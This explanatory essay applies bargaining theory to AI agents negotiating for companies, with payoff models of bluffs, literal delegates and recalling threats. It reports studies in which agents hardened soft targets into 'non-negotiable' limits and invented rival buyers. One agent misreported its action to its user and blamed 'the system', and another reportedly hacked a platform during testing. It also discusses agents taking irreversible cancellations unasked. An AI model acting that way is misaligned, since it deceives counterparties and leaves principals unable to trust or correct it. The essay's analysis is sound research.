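# Bluffing and Face-Saving Retreat When AI Agents Bargain for People

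## Threats, bluffs and backing down, and what changes with an AI delegate

Much bargaining relies on threats that nobody carries out. A firm threatens to take its business elsewhere, a union names a strike date, or a government warns of consequences, and when the other side doesn't give in, they quietly drop the threat and keep talking. AI agents now do some of this bargaining for people and companies. They write the messages, often take the actions as well, and keep a record of both. It is unclear whether people can still make empty threats and quietly back down when an agent bargains for them.

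Suppose a packaging supplier refuses to give a manufacturing company a discount. The company's buyer, furious, instructs the AI agent that runs the account to tell the supplier that the company will drop it on Friday unless it cuts its price. The buyer is bluffing. Finding a new supplier would take months and cost far more than the discount would save.

Companies already use AI to negotiate. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, the software company Pactum said its chatbot had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously, for an average saving of 3%. By July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* was describing agents that close deals at scale while companies work out how much authority to give them.

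### Threat, bluff and bluster

The buyer is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent bargains, and the AI agent is the delegate. The buyer dictated a threat, which is a statement that one will harm the other side unless it does as demanded. A bluff is a threat its maker has already decided not to carry out. Bluster is threatening words spoken in anger or for show, with no settled intention behind them. The buyer's outburst is probably nearer to bluster, because someone who is shouting may not have thought about what to do on Friday.

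Most of the theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who doubted that there is always a fact about whether a bargainer "means it". Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to twenty but says he is firmly resolved not to pay more than sixteen. If the seller gives in, the buyer may have felt perfectly resolved because he was sure the seller would yield, and may never have known what he would do otherwise. An abandoned threat is also poor evidence of a bluff. *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling's chapter on military deterrence, notes that nations do bluff, but that they also make threats sincerely and change their minds when the time comes.

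Two probabilities matter more than the threatener's state of mind. Follow-through is the probability that the threatener acts if the other side resists, and credibility is the target's estimate of that probability. A bluff works when credibility is high and follow-through is low. Low credibility and high follow-through are enough for a disaster, as when a supplier dismisses a threat that the other side then carries out.

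### The game of chicken

Game theorists model this kind of standoff as the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. Each cell in the table below lists the buyer's payoff first and the supplier's second. The numbers are arbitrary except for their order, which makes the game chicken because each side prefers winning to a draw, a draw to losing, and losing to a crash.

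| | Supplier gives way | Supplier holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer gives way** | 0, 0 (they split the difference) | −1, +1 (price stays) |
| **Buyer holds firm** | +1, −1 (price falls) | −10, −10 (they part) |

If both sides choose at once, the game has three stable outcomes. In two of them, one side holds firm and the other yields, but the game doesn't determine which side yields. In the third, each side holds firm 10% of the time, so they crash in one round out of a hundred on average.

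After the buyer makes a threat, the two sides move in turn. The supplier chooses first, and if it holds firm, the buyer must either carry out the threat (−10) or drop it (−1). The buyer prefers to drop it. A supplier who can read the table knows this, so it holds firm and collects +1.

Even a supplier who doubts the threat may do better to give way. If the supplier thinks the buyer will carry out the threat with probability *p*, holding firm has an average payoff of −10*p* + (1 − *p*), against −1 for giving way, so the supplier should yield once *p* passes 2/11, or about 18%. A bluff can therefore work if the supplier sees even a one-in-five chance that the buyer is angry enough to follow through.

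### Commitment, chance and the cost of conceding

Schelling argued that when a threat to do something that hurts both sides has failed, the threatener has no reason to carry it out. His main remedy was commitment, a step that penalizes going back on a threat or promise, or makes it impossible. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or forfeit $5,000. Paying any more than $16,000 would now bring his total above $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore really refuse a higher price, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

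Bargaining agents are another such device. Schelling pointed out that a principal can gain by giving an agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided the opponent can see that they are. He had messengers, insurers and legislatures in mind, so applying his argument to software is an inference. It is a small one, because he also mentioned trucks bearing a sign that the driver does not control the alarm and lock.

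A commitment helps only if the opponent can see it. If the packaging supplier knows that the agent will cancel on Friday regardless of how anyone feels by then, the supplier will probably cut the price. If the agent is bound to cancel but the supplier assumes the message is a bluff, the buyer has given up the freedom to retreat for nothing. Even visible commitments are risky, because both sides may commit to incompatible positions, and then neither can back down to save the deal.

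Schelling's other remedy was to threaten a risk. He thought that threateners must usually say they *will* act, because "I may act" admits that they still have a choice, and the opponent can guess what they will choose. Schelling (1980) described an exception, the "threat that leaves something to chance", which works when the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. Nobody believes "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive. In his purest version, a sealed box spins a roulette wheel once a day until the other side complies, and sets off a war if the wrong number comes up. On this account, the brink is a slope where someone may slip, rather than a cliff edge where they decide whether to jump.

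With the table's payoffs, a buyer who could set up a genuine 20% chance of a break would make the supplier give in, just as a certain break would. If the supplier resisted anyway, the buyer would lose 2.8 on average instead of 10. Schelling insisted that the uncertainty must come from the process and not from the threatener's own motives, or the threat looks like a bluff. An AI agent that its owner cannot fully predict might count as such a process, though Schelling was writing about false alarms and military crises.

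Backing down from a threat is harder than making one, and Schelling discussed it under the heading of casuistry. He wrote that a concession brings one closer to the opponent's position but also changes the opponent's estimate of one's firmness, because it may "mark a prior commitment as a fraud" and make the next commitment harder to believe. Whoever concedes therefore needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original commitment that the opponent also finds persuasive. The opponent has reason to help. A buyer may refuse to back down if doing so would look like a total defeat, so a sensible supplier offers the buyer an excuse.

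Schelling described a stage after a threat has failed but before it is carried out, when both parties want to undo the commitment but disagree about how. Quiet retreat happens at this stage. Discretion makes a threat safer because it leaves room to retreat, but any loophole the target can see beforehand weakens the threat. For maximum credibility, Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion.

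Schelling's historical accounts are less reliable than his logic. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that he misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, his main examples, because he relied on microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook. That is a reason to use his concepts but look elsewhere for evidence of how often people bluff or retreat.

### Ways of backing down

A face-saving retreat is a concession that the negotiator hides, excuses or plays down. Five forms are common, and the buyer could use any of them.

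- The deadline lapses. Friday passes, nobody mentions the ultimatum, and on Monday the usual order goes out. A threat meant to make someone act needs a date, or "tomorrow never comes", as Schelling put it, so this kind of threat comes with a moment at which silence will do.
- The demand changes its meaning. The supplier offers free delivery, and the buyer calls that the price cut. Schelling noticed the same move in wage talks, where fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure give a committed party an "out". He also described American officials arguing, after the Berlin wall went up, that it had not violated their essential rights.
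- The two sides trade in private. The supplier trims the price and the buyer promises a larger order next year, but only the price cut reaches the buyer's boss.
- A third party proposes the terms. A mediator from the trade association suggests a six-month price freeze, and each side accepts the mediator's idea without accepting the other's.
- Someone claims a misunderstanding. The buyer rings to explain that the message came out too strongly, and that Friday was only the date for reviewing the contract. States do this as well: in Schelling's account they test a border with a convoy or an overflight, and call it accidental or unauthorised if they meet resistance.

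Strategic ambiguity, which means being deliberately vague about what one will do and when, makes most of these easier. A negotiator who says "We will have to look at our options" has many more ways to back down than one who says "We drop you on Friday".

### Instruction, message, action, record

A delegated negotiation passes through four stages, and at each of them a human agent has some slack that a machine may lack.

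The buyer must first instruct the delegate. A human assistant can notice the anger in the order, wait an hour and ask whether the buyer really wants this. Some human delegates refuse outright. Fontaine (2024) opens an article on Schelling with a scene from a novel by Francis Walder, in which the king of France forbids his envoy to retreat even one step and the envoy replies, "Sire, find a soldier. I am a diplomat."

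An AI delegate may have only a person's words to go on, and that person may get to instruct it only once. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped a standing set of instructions for that person's agent. One participant asked for a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and the agent played the part, including the tears. Another wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Participants could not revise their instructions later, even if their mood changed. The experiment involved nothing like an angry ultimatum to a supplier, and the harm was slight, partly because Anthropic had not made the market especially adversarial. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales.

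A human agent can soften a threat when passing it on. If the boss says "Drop them on Friday", the agent might tell the supplier, "My boss is unhappy, and I'm not sure I can hold this account past the end of the week." The supplier understands the threat, but also that there is still room to negotiate.

Language models can also err in the other direction, by presenting a user's flexible preference as a fixed constraint. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, call this preference hardening and trace it to Schelling's commitment tactics. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In some, the agent could consult a simulated user, while in others it had only a written description of the user's wishes. The rate of preference hardening was 2.92% without a simulated user and 17.35% with one. In one run, the user described a figure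 as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned against inventing a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". A few agents also threatened to turn to rival buyers who did not exist in the game.

A user who talks may voice more soft preferences for the agent to harden, which could explain part of the rise, and more than four runs in five showed no hardening even with a user present. Pan and colleagues also found only a weak link between hardening and better deals (a median correlation of 0.08). Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an agent will convey its principal's position exactly as firmly as the principal stated it. The agent could state the buyer's bluster more firmly than the buyer did.

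When Friday arrives, a human agent can easily put off cancelling because the afternoon is busy or the supplier seems to deserve one more call. Software with access to the ordering system and a date in its instructions won't delay because it is busy. Whether it cancels depends on how much authority the company has given it. In *Project Deal*, the agents struck 186 deals without asking the people they represented for approval, an arrangement that Anthropic says it does not recommend for real use.

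Commercial practice seems to start more cautiously and then loosen. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement start-up Lio, described the progression in an interview summarised by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, a person approves the agent's proposal in every round. As trust grows, customers let the agent negotiate alone on purchases of thousands of dollars, then tens and even hundreds of thousands, while engineers stay involved in the largest strategic contracts. Keil sells the product, but the pattern is plausible. It would remove the pause for human approval first from small accounts that nobody is watching closely, which might well include a packaging contract.

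AI agents do not always do what they say they will, either. In one run by Pan and colleagues, an agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". Such a delegate could fail to carry out a threat that its principal meant.

The last stage is the record of the negotiation. People forget their threats or remember them favorably, and a phone call leaves little record. An AI delegate can leave a negotiation log, which stores its instructions, messages, reasoning and actions. The buyer's log would show the angry instruction, the ultimatum and then Monday's order at the old price. Vendors and the trade press present this record as an advantage. TechTarget's *7 benefits and use cases of AI in procurement* lists the audit trail among the technology's uses, and an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) promotes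 automated negotiation "within defined rules, with full auditability".

Automation also removes places where people used to talk off the record. Fortune (2021) observed that a supplier negotiating with a bot can no longer hope to get better terms by taking the purchasing manager to dinner or a round of golf. Suppliers who had those dinners could use them to make a private trade. Many small suppliers never had them, and Pactum says some of these suppliers felt more "heard" by the bot than they ever had by the company.

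### Two worries and four views

One worry is that a delegate will carry out a hollow threat. If the agent cancels the contract on Friday, both companies get the −10 that neither wanted. That would be an unendorsed conflict, meaning one that the principal, on reflection, would not have approved when deploying the AI.

The other worry is that concessions become visible, which changes both sides' incentives. Suppose that giving way costs either side 4 instead of 1, because a superior or a future trading partner can read about it. The supplier will now hold out until the threat's credibility reaches 5/11, or about 45%, up from 18%. If exposure pushed the buyer's cost of retreat above 10, the buyer would rather go through with the break, and the bluff would become a real threat. Leaders who threaten in public face a similar audience cost, which is the support they lose at home by threatening and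 then not acting.

People disagree about how much of this will happen, and four views recur. The most pessimistic is that delegates will carry out threats their principals meant only as bluffs. A more hopeful view is that delegates will bluff less, so the threats that remain will be believable, targets will give way in time, and fewer disputes will end in a breakdown. A third view is that opaque agents will add ambiguity, because neither side can tell what the other's agent will do or whether its owner could stop it. The fourth is that an intent-aligned agent, one that tries to do what its principal wants, would judge which threats the principal meant and drop the rest.

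## The case that automation turns bluffs into carried-out threats

The pessimistic argument is that if nobody intervenes on Friday, a human buyer's threat lapses, whereas an AI agent with the deadline in its instructions and access to the ordering system cancels the contract. To prevent that, the buyer has to remember the threat, admit that it was empty and tell the agent to stop.

Nothing has to malfunction for this to happen. The agent may even be trying to do what the buyer wants.

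### How a well-meaning agent starts an unwanted conflict

In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published three posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. They were concerned with disasters as large as wars between such systems. They concluded that people might still need to work on preventing these conflicts even if developers had achieved intent alignment, so that each system was trying to do what its overseer wanted.

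Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni define unendorsed conflict by what the principal would have endorsed, on reflection, when deploying the agent. The timing matters because the agent's own advice might distort the principal's judgment and lead the principal to approve of a fight when it starts, a kind of corruption they count among the dangers. The opening post sets a stricter condition, that none of the human principals involved would endorse the decisions behind the conflict, so a fight that one side's principal really wanted does not count. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni concede that "endorsed on reflection" is vague, and they set aside cases where people order their AI systems into an unjustified conflict.

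Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni lay out the causes as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the faults that must combine to produce it. Theirs has two branches, and an intent-aligned agent causes an unendorsed conflict only if both go wrong:

- **The agent falls short at bargaining.** Either it lacks some ability that cooperation requires, or it has misunderstood what its overseer wants from the negotiation.
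- **Consultation does not prevent the conflict.** The agent doesn't ask its overseer, or asking doesn't help.

The abilities they discuss include making believable commitments, disclosing private information in a way others can trust, and avoiding commitments that clash. An agent can misunderstand the overseer's "object-level preferences", such as how bad a particular conflict would be, or "meta-preferences", such as how the overseer would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. The buyer's agent would make the first kind of mistake if it assumed that packaging suppliers are easy to replace, and the second if it treated the ultimatum as final when the buyer would have wanted to reconsider after hearing the supplier's reply.

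### Why asking the principal may not help

An obvious objection is that the agent should just ask its overseer. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni largely agree. An agent trying to do what its overseer wants should check its understanding whenever it can, especially before doing anything irreversible. The pessimistic view therefore holds only if something prevents the agent from checking.

Speed is one way automation might turn a bluff into a carried-out threat. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents acting for different people would move far too quickly for human methods of resolving conflicts to keep up. A Friday deadline leaves plenty of time for a phone call, but two agents exchanging offers overnight might go from a first offer to a cancelled contract before either principal wakes up and can intervene.

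The buyer's answer on Friday also comes too late if the agent has already committed to the cancellation by making it automatic and telling the supplier so. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni worry about the same problem at the design stage, where developers might lock in an architecture that handles commitments or private information badly. An overseer who discovers the flaw during a dispute cannot redesign the system in time.

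Finally, an agent that has misread its principal may not detect any need to ask. The preference hardening that Pan and colleagues measured is a mild case, since an agent that calls a soft target "non-negotiable" has already stopped treating it as open. Even if the agent asks, the answer may be unreliable. A buyer who has spent a week reading the agent's summaries of the supplier's stubbornness could well tell it to go ahead.

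### How much of this applies to a hollow threat

Parts of the argument apply unchanged to the packaging dispute. Even without an AGI or a war, the agent can misjudge how much a break would cost, fail to consult, or commit itself too early.

Other parts of the argument need extending, because Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni do not discuss a principal who dictates a threat without meaning it. Their agent misunderstands preferences that the overseer has, at worst, expressed badly. A bluffer misstates those preferences to convince the supplier, and the agent reads the same words. That makes a misunderstanding more likely than in their general case, though this conclusion is an inference from their argument.

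The idea of a literal delegate, which carries out every threat it has been told to make, is a bigger extension. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* quotes a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that separates an agent that does what I instruct, one that does what I intend, and one that does what I would want if I were rational and informed. All three would behave alike on most orders, but a bluff is an instruction to threaten a break that the person intends to avoid. A delegate that follows only the instruction is not intent-aligned, so it falls outside the fault tree, which describes agents that are trying to do what their overseers want. It would reach the same bad outcome more directly, if real AI systems behave this way.

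The posts also give no estimate of how often both branches would fail, beyond the claim that the conditions may sometimes hold. Putting numbers on a threat helps show how large the effect could be and who would want it.

### A model with three cases

Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target yields. If the target resists and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener loses 6 and the target loses 20. If the target resists and the threatener backs down, neither gains or loses anything. The target's loss from yielding varies between disputes, with every value from 0 to 30 equally likely, and only the target knows it. These numbers are invented to show how the quantities are related.

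The target of a threat compares what it would lose by yielding with what it can expect to lose by resisting, as the packaging supplier did in the game of chicken. The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on this comparison in 1959. He used the term "critical risk" for the probability of attack at which a victim should start to comply. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells his example of a New York bank teller who handed over $3,420 after an elderly woman gave him a note and showed him a glass of clear liquid that she said was acid. On Ellsberg's analysis, the teller had reason to comply if he thought the probability of an attack was above his critical risk, even if he thought an attack was unlikely.

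In this model, the target loses 20 if the threat is carried out, so with an expected follow-through of *p*, it loses 20*p* on average by resisting. The target yields whenever it would lose less by yielding, which happens with probability 20*p*/30.

A human threatener carries out 30% of threats that are resisted, and the target knows it. A target who resists loses 20 × 0.3 = 6 on average, so the target yields when the loss from yielding is less than 6, which happens in 6/30, or 20%, of disputes. In the other 80%, the threatener acts three times in ten, which makes 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of all disputes. The threatener quietly retreats in the remaining 56%. The threatener's average payoff is 0.2 × 10 − 0.24 × 6 = 0.56.

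A literal delegate has a follow-through of 1, and the target again knows this. A target that resists loses the full 20, so the target yields 20/30 of the time, or 67%. The delegate carries out the threat in the other 33%. The threatener's average payoff is 0.667 × 10 − 0.333 × 6 = 4.67.

If the target mistakes a literal delegate for a human, it still expects a follow-through rate of 0.3, so it yields only 20% of the time. But the delegate carries out the threat every time the target resists, which is 80% of disputes. The threatener's average payoff is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8.

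The table also includes the target's average loss, which combines what the target gives up by yielding with the damage it suffers when it resists.

| | Human | Delegate known to be literal | Literal delegate mistaken for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through the target expects | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Actual follow-through | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Target yields | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| Threatener's side acts | 24% | 33% | 80% |
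| Threatener quietly retreats | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Threatener's average payoff | 0.56 | 4.67 | −2.8 |
| Target's average loss | 5.4 | 13.3 | 16.6 |

The mistaken case best fits the pessimistic view. The supplier correctly judges that the buyer rarely follows through, and that judgment leads it into a break that neither company wanted. In terms of the fault tree, the missing ability is disclosure, because the buyer's side either had no convincing way to tell the supplier what the agent would do on Friday or did not think to try.

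Mistakes of this kind should become rarer as the targets of threats learn. A supplier that has lost one account to an automatic cancellation will take the next ultimatum more seriously. But the supplier loses a contract each time it learns this, and if it negotiates with hundreds of customers, it may have to learn it separately for each customer's software.

### Why a principal might want a literal delegate anyway

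The known literal delegate carries out more threats than the human does, 33% against 24%, and still earns its principal about eight times as much. This is because, as *Credible Commitments* explains, a threat reduces its maker's payoff when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it works. Raising the target's compliance from 20% to 67% brings in an extra 4.67 on average, while the additional failures take away only 0.56.

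*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a costly threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. A delegate that follows its instructions literally binds its principal irrevocably, as Schelling's agents with unchangeable instructions did. A company can buy such a delegate more easily than it can gain a reputation for being irrational.

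The advantage depends little on the cost of carrying out the threat. With everything else unchanged, a delegate known to be literal does better than the human until that cost reaches 50, although above 20 the principal would do better making no threats.

The delegate's advantage depends on targets knowing that they face a literal delegate. Suppose that some targets recognise this and the rest assume that a human will decide. Once 45% of targets recognise the delegate, the principal does as well with it as with a human threatener. At that point, the delegate carries out 59% of its threats, compared with 24% for the human. A company that looked only at its average results would see no reason to go back to the human, even though it was now breaking with its suppliers more than twice as often. Researchers have tested whether people do find automated threats more believable, using threats of automated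 nuclear retaliation.

The principal gains by making the targets worse off. When the threatener switches from a human to a known literal delegate, its average payoff rises by 4.1 and the target's average loss rises by 7.9. Suppliers would then have a motive to install their own literal delegates, instructed never to yield. Two such delegates would face the problem of incompatible commitments.

Some of these breaks may not be "unendorsed". A principal who understands the numbers and chooses the literal delegate has accepted in advance that one threat in three will end in a break, and that each break is a loss. By the definition of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, such a break is arguably endorsed, and better alignment would not prevent it. No sensible principal would approve the mistaken case, with its average loss of 2.8. The pessimistic view therefore contains two complaints: some principals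 will suffer breaks they never wanted, and others will knowingly impose more breaks on everybody else.

### Are capable models literal?

The model assumes that the delegate does exactly what it has been told. The buyer only told the agent to tell the supplier that the company would drop it on Friday. A literal agent would send that message without cancelling anything, which would make it ideal for bluffing. The agent might carry out the threat if the buyer instead gave it a conditional order, such as "if they haven't cut the price by Friday, cancel", or if it inferred such an order from the threat it had just sent. Some principals will give the conditional order because the two orders sound the same to them when they are angry.

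Recent documentation suggests that models follow specific orders closely. *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's announcement of a model released in 2026, warns that the model "takes the instructions literally" where earlier ones read them loosely or skipped parts, and advises users to revise their old prompts accordingly. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes a later model that will follow very specific instructions even when a change of course might be better. Both documents are mainly about software work, and neither reports a test involving threats. But the buyer needs the agent to change course if the supplier refuses the price cut on Thursday and offers free delivery instead.

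A bluffer could avoid much of this by telling the agent that the threat is a bluff. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, reports that the model tends to perform better when it knows the intent behind a request. But the angry buyer probably won't think to explain, and a calmer one may not want to put "we don't mean this" in writing.

The companies that make these models say they want something other than literal obedience. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* says its models should apply broad principles and use good judgment, because rigid rules can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and OpenAI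 acknowledged that its models do not yet fully live up to it.

The new text also rejects the opposite extreme. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage warning that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should instead raise overlooked consequences and let the person choose. It should also check when it expects the person might not endorse a request on reflection, and the document gives an angry email as an example of something a user might regret. A delegate that followed this guidance would ask the buyer about their threat instead of quietly dropping it, so the outcome would again depend on whether consultation works.

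A less literal agent is not necessarily milder, either. CNA connects the revision to an incident in which one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. An agent that puts the discount ahead of the exact wording of its orders might press the supplier in ways the buyer never mentioned.

On this evidence, the premise that AI agents take instructions literally is too strong as a general claim about capable AI. It is most believable for clear conditional orders with a deadline, and many ultimatums have that form.

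### Can the principal take the threat back?

If the buyer can call off the cancellation on Friday morning, even a delegate that takes instructions literally does little damage. The published rules favour the buyer. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. The 2026 revision keeps that principle and, as thezvi reports, applies it to people who try to restrain themselves in advance. If a user has told the model never to let them order sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake, the model checks first. If the user still wants the cake, the model orders it. Thezvi objects that you should be able to "tie yourself to the mast" more firmly. The revision also requires models to support correction and shutdown.

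However, the user still has to tell the agent to withdraw an ultimatum, and people usually back down by saying nothing. Between people, a few days of silence on the subject would be a strong hint that the ultimatum had been dropped. But the 2025 text advises the model to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject. A buyer who spends Wednesday and Thursday talking to the agent about warehouse space has not withdrawn the ultimatum.

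The agent could ask before acting, and the same 2025 text calls for extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. Its examples are deleting a file and sending an email, so both the threat and the cancellation would qualify. Thezvi notes that the 2026 revision made controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override. An impatient buyer could therefore turn off some of that caution.

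Companies also have commercial reasons to have their agents ask fewer questions. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 describes runs that last for hours and offers developers two passages to include in their instructions. One tells the model to pause for the user before a destructive or irreversible action. The other, meant for automated pipelines, tells the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, and that it should carry on with reversible actions that follow from the original request. Under the second passage, Friday's outcome may depend on whether the agent classifies a cancellation as reversible. The ordering system might let anyone reinstate an account with one click, even though the supplier has already promised its capacity to somebody else. The guide also mentions a rare fault in which the model announces an action late in a long session and then stops without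 taking it, which would occasionally prevent a cancellation.

Suppose the buyer can try to recall the delegate's threats. Like the human threatener, the buyer would want to drop 70% of the threats that meet resistance, but the order to stop arrives too late half the time. Follow-through is then 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. If suppliers still expect 0.3, the delegate carries out 0.8 × 0.65 = 52% of all threats, more than double the human rate, and the principal loses 1.12 on average.

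If the buyer could reliably recall the agent, the danger would disappear, but so would the reason for wanting a literal delegate. The buyer would do best with a delegate that the supplier believes is unstoppable but that the buyer can secretly stop. It would earn 6.67 on average, more than any of the three cases, without ever carrying out a threat. But if suppliers know that the agent obeys the buyer's latest instruction, they have no reason to treat its ultimatum as more binding than the buyer's own, and they will go back to expecting a follow-through of about 0.3.

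To get the full benefit, a company must therefore give up its ability to call off the threat, and suppliers must be able to see that it has done so. OpenAI's 2025 rules partly allow this, because an application developer's instructions outrank a user's. A company could put the Friday cancellation in the developer's instructions, where the buyer could not override it, although whoever controls the application still could. It could also schedule the cancellation in the ordering system. No language model would be involved after the message goes out, so the guidance about checking, caution and human intent would not apply on Friday.

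## The case that less bluffing means less conflict

People end up in fights partly because they cannot tell real threats from empty ones. On the hopeful view, AI agents that never bluff should therefore cause fewer fights. This theory comes from the study of war, and applying it to them is an inference.

### Why rational parties fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle that war is costly, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it expects to win and saves the cost of fighting. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100, and if they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31 is better for both. More generally, if one side would win with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *a* and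 *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the first side between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational parties might miss such a deal. One is that each side has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and has reason to misrepresent it. A state can't learn the truth by asking, because if it demanded less from opponents who sounded tough, every opponent would sound tough. In Fearon's model, announcements that require no sacrifice don't change the risk of war. The state has to guess, and Powell (2006) describes its choice as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer makes war less likely but gives more away.

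To be believed, a state must do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing its troops. Fearon warns that such signals can themselves make war more likely.

His main example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want to reveal how firmly Germany backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for anyone to back down.

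The other reason for conflict is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal, even if they know everything about each other. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. This led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

Bluffing belongs to the first cause, and every bluff gives targets a reason to dismiss the next sincere threat. Delegates that told the truth, or that the other side could inspect, would remove that reason. They would not remove the second cause, commitment problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI, rates commitment problems as the greater danger.

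### When a certain threat is never carried out

In the earlier model, whether less bluffing means less conflict depends on how much the threat would hurt. When a target loses 20 if the threat is carried out, the hopeful view looks wrong: a delegate that targets knew to be literal carried out its threat in 33% of disputes, against 24% for a human. If the target would lose 30 instead, with everything else unchanged, nobody has a reason to resist a certain threat, because yielding never means losing more than 30. Every target therefore yields, and the delegate never has to carry out its threat.

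The human threatener still follows through 30% of the time. A target therefore expects to lose 9 by resisting, and yields in 30% of disputes. The target resists in the other 70%, and the human carries out the threat in 30% of those, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of all disputes. The literal delegate causes fewer breaks than the human whenever the harm is above about 23.

A delegate that is only somewhat more reliable than a person can cause more breaks. If the harm is 30 and the threatener is known to follow through with probability *p*, it carries out its threat in *p*(1 − *p*) of disputes. This share peaks at 25% when *p* is one half. Breaks become rarer than they were with the human only when follow-through rises above 70%.

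The literal delegate also prevents conflict by making every target surrender. A gentler honest delegate would refuse to bluff. If the principal knows in advance which 30% of threats they would carry out, this delegate sends only those. The table compares the three arrangements at a harm of 30, assuming targets know which one they face.

| | Human who bluffs | Delegate that carries out every threat | Delegate that sends only sincere threats |
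|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes with a threat | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Threatener's side acts | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Threatener's average payoff | 1.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Target's average loss | 7.65 | 15 | 4.5 |

Both sides do better with the delegate that sends only sincere threats than with the human. This also holds at a harm of 20, where breaks fall from 24% of disputes to 10%. The result supports the hopeful view, and it does not depend on scaring everyone into giving in.

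This reduction in conflict depends on trust. If targets still expect follow-through on 30% of threats, they resist 70% of the sincere ones, and the delegate acts in 21% of disputes, as often as the human did. The principal no longer wins anything by bluffing, and the average payoff falls to −0.36, so the first company to adopt an honest delegate may be worse off. Once suppliers do trust the delegate, a buyer who can trick it into making an empty threat gains 10 each time. This restores Fearon's incentive to misrepresent, so suppliers would need some way to check the software as well as its messages. If Schelling was right that bargainers often don't know whether they mean their threats, the buyer may also be unable to tell the delegate which ones are sincere.

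Honesty can also weaken a principal's bargaining position. The essay *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* describes a hypothetical AI lab that admits it could accept a six-month pause, which gives a rival lab information to exploit. A buyer's delegate would face the same problem if the supplier asked whether the buyer was prepared to leave. The delegate could decline to answer, but if delegates with a real threat always say yes, the supplier will infer from a refusal that the buyer isn't prepared to leave.

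### Targets who hold out, and threats that misfire

The peaceful result at a harm of 30 assumes that every target can yield, but some cannot, such as a packaging supplier whose bank forbids it to sell below a certain price. If 10% of targets cannot yield, the literal delegate breaks with that 10%, which is still less than the human's 22%. It does worse than the human once more than about 23% of targets cannot yield.

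Others could yield but have good reasons to refuse. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. A supplier with hundreds of customers might likewise give up one account to show the rest that ultimatums don't work. It might also worry, as Finland did, that one concession would lead to more demands. If cutting the price costs the supplier 20 and it expects the same demand next year, yielding costs 40, more than the 30 it would lose from a break. Making the threat more certain won't change the supplier's mind, because it needs a believable promise that the buyer won't demand more.

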